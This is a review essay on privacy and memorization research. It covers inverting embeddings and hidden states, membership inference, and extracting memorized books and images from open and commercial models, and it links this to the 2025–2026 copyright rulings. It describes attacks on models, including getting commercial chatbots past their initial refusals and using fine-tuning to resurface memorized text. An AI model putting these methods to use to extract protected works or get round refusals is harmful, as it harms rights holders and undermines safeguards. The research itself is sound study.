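A sentence embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage. Search systems store large numbers of them, often on the assumption that nobody could read the original text from the vectors. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this assumption is unsafe. Given an embedding $e$ and the embedding model $\phi$ that produced it, their method, vec2text, looks for the text

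$$\hat x=\arg\max_x\cos(\phi(x),e).$$

There are too many possible texts to try them all, so a trained language model makes a first guess from the target embedding $e$. The system embeds the guess, then gives a second model the guess, its embedding, $e$ and the difference between the two embeddings. The second model writes a corrected version, and the process repeats.

The system's first guess was never exactly right for 32-token Wikipedia passages. After 50 rounds of correction, it recovered 41% of them exactly, or 92% when it kept several candidates at each round. Longer passages were much harder to recover. With an OpenAI embedding model, exact recovery fell from 61% for passages of about 32 tokens to 8% for passages averaging 81 tokens.

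Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to newer embedding models from OpenAI and Mistral. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, five rounds of correction and no extra candidates, so their results aren't directly comparable with the 92%. For OpenAI's model, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalization. Exact recovery was lowest for short pieces of code. They suggest that stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health-related instructions easier to recover. If so, some of the recovered words came from English patterns the inverting model had learned, not from the embedding.

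A text can be recovered from its embedding even if the embedding model hasn't stored the text. Morris and colleagues recovered a passage from a Wikipedia article of June 2023, which the models hadn't seen in training. They also recovered 89% of the full names in short extracts from clinical notes, although these were fake names that other researchers had inserted where the real ones had been removed. An embedding is large enough to hold such details. If a vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, a 32-token passage contains at most 480 bits, while an embedding of 768 numbers at 16 bits each has 12,288.

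### Rebuilding a prompt from hidden states

A language model's activations, or hidden states, can identify a prompt even more precisely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability 1 over the random starting weights, any two different prompts give different final vectors at their last tokens. A mapping is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

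The proof considers the squared distance between the vectors for two prompts $s$ and $s'$ as a function of the weights $\theta$:

$$h(\theta)=\|r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\|^2.$$

The usual components of a transformer are real-analytic, which is an especially strong form of smoothness, so $h$ is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. To rule out the first possibility, Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate the two prompts. In the simplest case, each prompt is a single token whose vector is one number, so $h=(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2$. This is zero only if the two numbers are equal, which has probability zero when we draw them at random from a continuous range. They then prove that the probability of $h=0$ remains zero after any finite number of ordinary gradient descent steps.

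The result holds for an untrained network with random weights, so it can't be evidence that a model stores its training data. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that the result applies only to inputs made of real tokens. With arbitrary input vectors, very different inputs can give the same output.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so a full-length prompt can contain about 16,000 bits. The smallest version's last-token vector has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16-bit precision. Some full-length prompts must therefore share a vector at that precision, but they may be almost impossible to find. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the vectors for every pair of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no matches in any of the six models they tested. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric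 Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact matches in Llama 3 or Qwen models, but finds that the hardest pairs become harder to separate with longer prompts and more coarsely rounded activations.

Nikolaou and colleagues developed SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the model's weights and the hidden state at every position in one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token fixed and finds each later token in the same way. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On GPT-2, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens in an average of 28 seconds each. About ten of these prompts were random sequences of tokens, which are very unlikely to have appeared in the training data.

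By the theorem, the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but finding the prompt efficiently from that vector is still an open problem. SIPIT avoids this problem by using a separate vector for each token.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) uses a different search, which adjusts a continuous vector for each position and converts it to a token only at the end. On 10-token prompts, it recovered 66.9% exactly with standard settings and 97.5% with a longer search and more candidate tokens. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbors, but the search recovered the words that carried most of the content almost perfectly. This suggests that the search is limited by the arrangement of the embeddings, not by how well the model has learned the words. On the same prompts, SIPIT was faster and made no errors.

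All these methods need vectors produced by running the text through a model. If a company leaks the hidden states from a user's conversation, an attacker may be able to reconstruct the conversation from them. But an attacker who downloads only the model doesn't have the hidden states of its training documents, and would need the documents to compute them.

### Starting from the weights alone

Researchers have come closest to recovering examples from weights alone with small autoencoders that returned training images when repeatedly fed their own output. A few researchers have also tried to reconstruct training data from the weights of other small image networks by using gradients to adjust candidate inputs. Reconstructing text is harder because tokens are discrete and can't change gradually.

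Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, therefore tried to find substitutes for the training data. They assume access to a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_f$. If $u(x)$ is the weight update that training on document $x$ would produce, their method chooses a set of public documents $B$ to make

$$\sum_{x\in B}u(x)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0)$$

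as large as possible. In other words, it looks for documents that would push the original model toward the fine-tuned one. The full method repeats the comparison at several points between the two sets of weights.

They tested this on a model fine-tuned to sort news stories into four categories. They chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages labeled by that model and trained a new model on them. The new model reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% when trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% when trained on the real data, so the weights contained some information about the task. But the chosen passages were only slightly more similar to the real news stories than random passages were, with an average distance of 1.07 instead of 1.11. The method found text that had a similar effect on the model, but it didn't recover any of the news stories.

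### What membership inference shows

Membership inference also starts from the trained model, but it requires a candidate example. In one of the strongest versions, researchers train many reference models on random halves of a dataset. They then check whether the target model's loss on the candidate is closer to the losses of reference models that trained on it or of those that didn't.

Suppose the average loss per token on a 50-token passage is usually about 3.0 for models that trained on it and 3.1 for models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. A loss of 2.95 is then 2.7 times as likely if the model trained on the passage. But a model with that loss gives the whole passage a probability of $e^{-147.5}$, or about $10^{-64}$, so we could never expect the model to write the passage out, even though the passage has affected it.

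Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in practice. They attacked a language model with 140 million weights, trained for one pass over about 7 million examples. Of the 1,000 examples their attack rated most likely to be in the training set, 713 were. The researchers then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated its chance of producing the next 50. Even for the most easily extracted of the 713, they would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

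Membership inference was also not very accurate under ordinary training conditions. With 128 reference models, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models of every size tested, up to a billion weights. It reached 0.80 only when the researchers trained the 140-million-weight model on the same data ten times.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these attacks often flag unseen examples that closely resemble a training example. They conclude that the attacks can identify a group of similar examples that the model has memorized, but can't reliably identify which of them were in the training data.

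Even a correct result therefore shows only that an example affected the model, not that the model can reproduce it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains that successful extraction implies that the text was in the training data, but text in the training data may not be extractable.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that ordinary membership inference can't prove to a third party that a large model was trained on particular data. To know how often the test would wrongly flag that data, we would need versions of the model trained without it, and retraining a large model is too expensive. They consider the test sound for planted data, such as a random string, because the owner can compare the model's loss on that string with its loss on equally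 random strings that nobody published. They also accept extraction as proof, since a model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by chance.

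## Extraction from released models and the dispute over whether a model contains copies

Researchers have extracted long passages of books and near-exact copies of training images from widely used models. Their results matter in copyright cases, where judges must decide whether the model itself is a copy. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers a week apart.

### Training images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

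Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. A model that has memorized a picture tends to return it whatever the starting noise, so they looked for captions that produced at least ten nearly identical pictures. They then measured the distance between each candidate $a$ and a training image $b$:

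$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i(a_i-b_i)^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the picture. They counted a distance of up to 0.15 as a copy. (Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.) Ninety-four images met this standard, and checking by eye brought the total to 109.

The method extracted one image from Stable Diffusion for every 3,200 captions tested. The rate for ordinary captions must be far lower, because most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-copies in the training data. The same method extracted 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images in the training set of Imagen, a Google model that wasn't public. This higher rate doesn't show that Imagen memorized more, because the 350,000 captions tested on Stable Diffusion included many whose images had fewer duplicates. In a better comparison, Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images in its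 training set, each of which occurred only once, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 most unusual images in its own.

There are fewer results for later models. Webster's search of Stable Diffusion 2 and Lian and colleagues' test of Stable Diffusion 3 found little copying. But prompts that reveal copying in one model may miss the images another has memorized, so these low counts don't establish that newer models copy less.

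### How much of a book can an open-weight model reproduce?

For text, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports results for individual books. It tests 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 of the nearly 200,000 books in Books3, a pirated collection. The researchers chose half of the books at random and half by hand, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who had sued Meta.

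They gave a model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

$$p=\prod_{t=51}^{100}P(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}).$$

They counted the continuation as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts on average. This threshold is strict because the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average. They repeated the test every ten characters, about 27,000 times for *The Great Gatsby*, and calculated how much of each book lay within at least one extracted continuation.

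The table shows the results at higher thresholds for the first *Harry Potter* book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. All three models were trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | Extracted at $p \ge 1\%$ | At $p \ge 10\%$ | At $p \ge 50\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
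| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most books resembled *Sandman Slim*, but averages are a poor guide to any particular book. Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of only about 0.6% on random passages from Books3, yet it had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Models of similar size also differed. At the 0.1% threshold, the researchers extracted 49% of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B but only 4% from a DeepSeek model and 6% from a Qwen model.

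A low figure may also mean the prompts were too short. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's figure rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Longer prompts didn't raise the figure in this way for a novel published after the model's training ended. Apart from its copyright notice and popular quotations, every continuation was more than a trillion times less likely than the threshold. High figures therefore don't come from the model guessing well from a long prompt.

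These tests prompt the model with real text from the book each time, which someone trying to read the book would not have. For *Harry Potter*, the researchers therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words and let it continue from its own output, adding chapter headings when it stopped. The model produced almost the entire book, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers describe this as an extreme case.

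### Books from four commercial models

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their developers train them to refuse such requests and often filter the output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025 on 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States. They supplied a short opening from each book and asked the model to keep going. Two models did so when asked, and the other two at first refused. The researchers counted only nearly word-for-word passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. These are their results for the first *Harry Potter* book:

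| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

The table's percentages can't be used to rank the models because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% may reflect the refusal more than what the model had memorized. *Harry Potter* was also unusual, since most combinations of book and model yielded 10% or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of three other books. Newer models have since replaced all four.

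The control was a novel published on July 31, 2025, after training had ended for all four models. As expected, none of them could continue even its opening. But they also failed at this stage with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in Books3, so failure doesn't show that a book was absent from the training data. The recovered passages, some of them thousands of words long, are much better evidence that a book was included.

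GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* had the right characters and events but no matching passage long enough to count as extraction. Like the picture of Darth Vader on a bicycle, it shows that a model has learned about a work, but it doesn't copy the work.

### Fine-tuning on one author brings out others

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on novels by Haruki Murakami. They gave the models descriptions of scenes from books by 32 other authors, generated 100 versions of each scene, and counted every word of the book that fell within a run of at least five words matching a generated version.

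Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's coverage averaged 7% and its longest match was 26 words. After fine-tuning on Murakami's novels, coverage averaged 49% across the three models, and some matches exceeded 460 words. The novels can't have supplied the text of other authors' books, so that text must already have been in the weights.

The average overstates the amount of copying. More than three-quarters of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words, which a model might produce by chance when told what happens in a scene. Runs of at least 50 words covered only about 3% of an average book. The evidence is much stronger for a few books. In GPT-4o's output, for example, runs of at least 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

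A test on Llama 3.1 405B helps explain what fine-tuning did. The base model, which had not been trained as a chatbot, reached 92% coverage. The chatbot version reached between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Chatbot training had evidently made the text harder to extract without removing it, much as pruned versions of Stable Diffusion could still produce their memorized images.

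Liu and colleagues think fine-tuning works by exposing a model again to the kind of text it originally trained on. In a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. Woolf's prose also differs from those stories in style, which could explain the difference in results. Recent literary fiction that the models had never seen would make a better comparison.

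They also propose that models store passages as a network of related meanings. Among GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 40% came from a different part of the book than the one described, and these passages tended to resemble the description. This evidence comes entirely from outputs, however, and a model could retrieve a similar scene instead of the one described even if it stored the passages separately.

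### Too small to hold everything

One argument that a model doesn't contain copies is that it is far too small to hold its training data. According to Nasr and colleagues, Stable Diffusion has 890 million weights and was trained on 160 million images. (The two billion images mentioned above probably include those used in earlier stages of training.) At 32 bits per weight, the model takes up about 3.6 gigabytes, or 22 bytes per image.

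A compressed image of 16,384 numbers, at 16 bits each, needs about 33 kilobytes. If the weights held nothing else, they could hold at most about 109,000 images in this form, or 0.07% of the training set. But the 109 images that Nasr and colleagues extracted would need only a thousandth of the model's size.

*The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, or 2.2 million bits uncompressed. At the estimated 3.6 bits per weight, storing it would take about 600,000 weights, less than 0.001% of a 70-billion-weight model. A model's size limits how much it can store in total, but is almost no help in determining whether it stores a particular work, which is usually the issue in copyright cases.

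### Is a memorized work a copy?

In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement. Liu and colleagues say their results contradict both statements. OpenAI has since taken a narrower position. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), the company says its models store no copies that someone could simply retrieve, and instead learn statistical relationships.

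A model can learn statistical relationships and still store a text. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that a memorized work consists of statistical relationships strong enough to regenerate it. Given the opening of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B assigns such high probabilities to the words that come next in the book that the relationships amount to the book.

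Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that memorized text must be in the weights because it could not come from anywhere else. US copyright law defines a copy as an object from which someone can perceive or reproduce a work, whatever the format. A film saved at a lower resolution is still a copy under this definition, and they argue that a model that can regenerate a novel is one too. Such a copy does not necessarily infringe, since the work may be in the public domain or the use may be fair.

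The economist Tyler Cowen objected that a toothpick would infringe too, because you could find any newspaper article in it if you measured its length precisely enough and translated the digits into English. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the article would come from the instructions for measuring and translating, not from the toothpick, just as a program that repeats its input can produce any article it is given.

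This suggests comparing the information in the prompt with the information in the output. The first few words of *Harry Potter* contain almost none of the remaining text. The text embeddings found by the longest searches in Stable Diffusion supplied much more of the output themselves, because they could produce even photographs that the model had not memorized.

Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will apply a stricter test than Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, finding a copy in a model only if extracting the work is straightforward. They consider this unsatisfying as policy. Lemley discloses that he previously represented defendants in some of the cases they discuss. The test would be hard to apply to GPT-4o, which reproduced very little of books like *Coraline* when asked directly but much longer passages after fine-tuning. The answer would depend on how much effort the court considers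 reasonable.

US courts have rejected claims that a model is a derivative work just because it was trained on someone's work, but according to Lemley and Cooper they haven't yet decided whether a model that memorized a work is a copy of it. Authors also have difficulty suing as a group, since a model may have memorized one author's novel and almost nothing of another's.

### The rulings in Munich and London

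GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that ChatGPT could produce large portions of a song's lyrics almost exactly when simply asked for them. The court ruled in November 2025 that the models contained reproductions of the lyrics, even if these took the form of probability values. OpenAI has appealed.

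The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026. According to DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO*, GEMA's prompts contained each song's lyrics, title and style but nothing about its melody, harmony or rhythm. Any musical resemblance beyond what the style suggested therefore had to come from the model or chance. Suno argued that its weights held only general patterns. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard detail but can still contain a copy.

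The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London. BananaIP's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion* explains that Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts concerned. The High Court still had to decide whether the model itself was an infringing copy, and ruled that it wasn't. Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* explains that such a copy must at some time have contained or stored the work, which Stable Diffusion had not.

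This is hard to reconcile with the 109 extracted images if it is taken as a general statement about Stable Diffusion. But those images don't show that the model memorized any of the photographs Getty was suing over. The Munich court saw near-exact lyrics, whereas the London court no longer had to decide a claim about outputs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the London court might have ruled differently if it had seen evidence that the weights retained copies.

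In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that Getty would put its case to the Court of Appeal that week.

### What could evidence from inside the model add?

Of these rulings, the first Munich decision came closest to using research on the inside of models. The court relied on studies indicating that training data can remain in a model's parameters. But it rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify where the lyrics were stored. It was enough that the model could generate them, so evidence about particular neurons or layers would have added little to GEMA's case.

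Internal evidence could be more useful when a model doesn't output the work. A refusal, a filter, or a change to the weights that blocks only the usual prompt can hide a memorized text. If a developer said it had removed a photograph, an expert could search for an embedding that makes the model generate it and check whether the search succeeds faster than for photographs the model never memorized. Internal access could also help developers. If a control model trained without a passage writes the same continuation, the passage was probably easy to guess.

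Unusual attention patterns, a large gap between predictions, or a photograph rebuilt from its own latent code would be poor evidence that a model contains a copy of a work, because none of them shows that the work is stored in the model's weights.

Where a model stores a memorized work could matter most after a court has found infringement. US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* points out that this could include a whole model. If researchers could delete one novel without damaging the rest of the model, a court could order that instead. So far, attempts to erase a single passage have usually damaged other memorized text.
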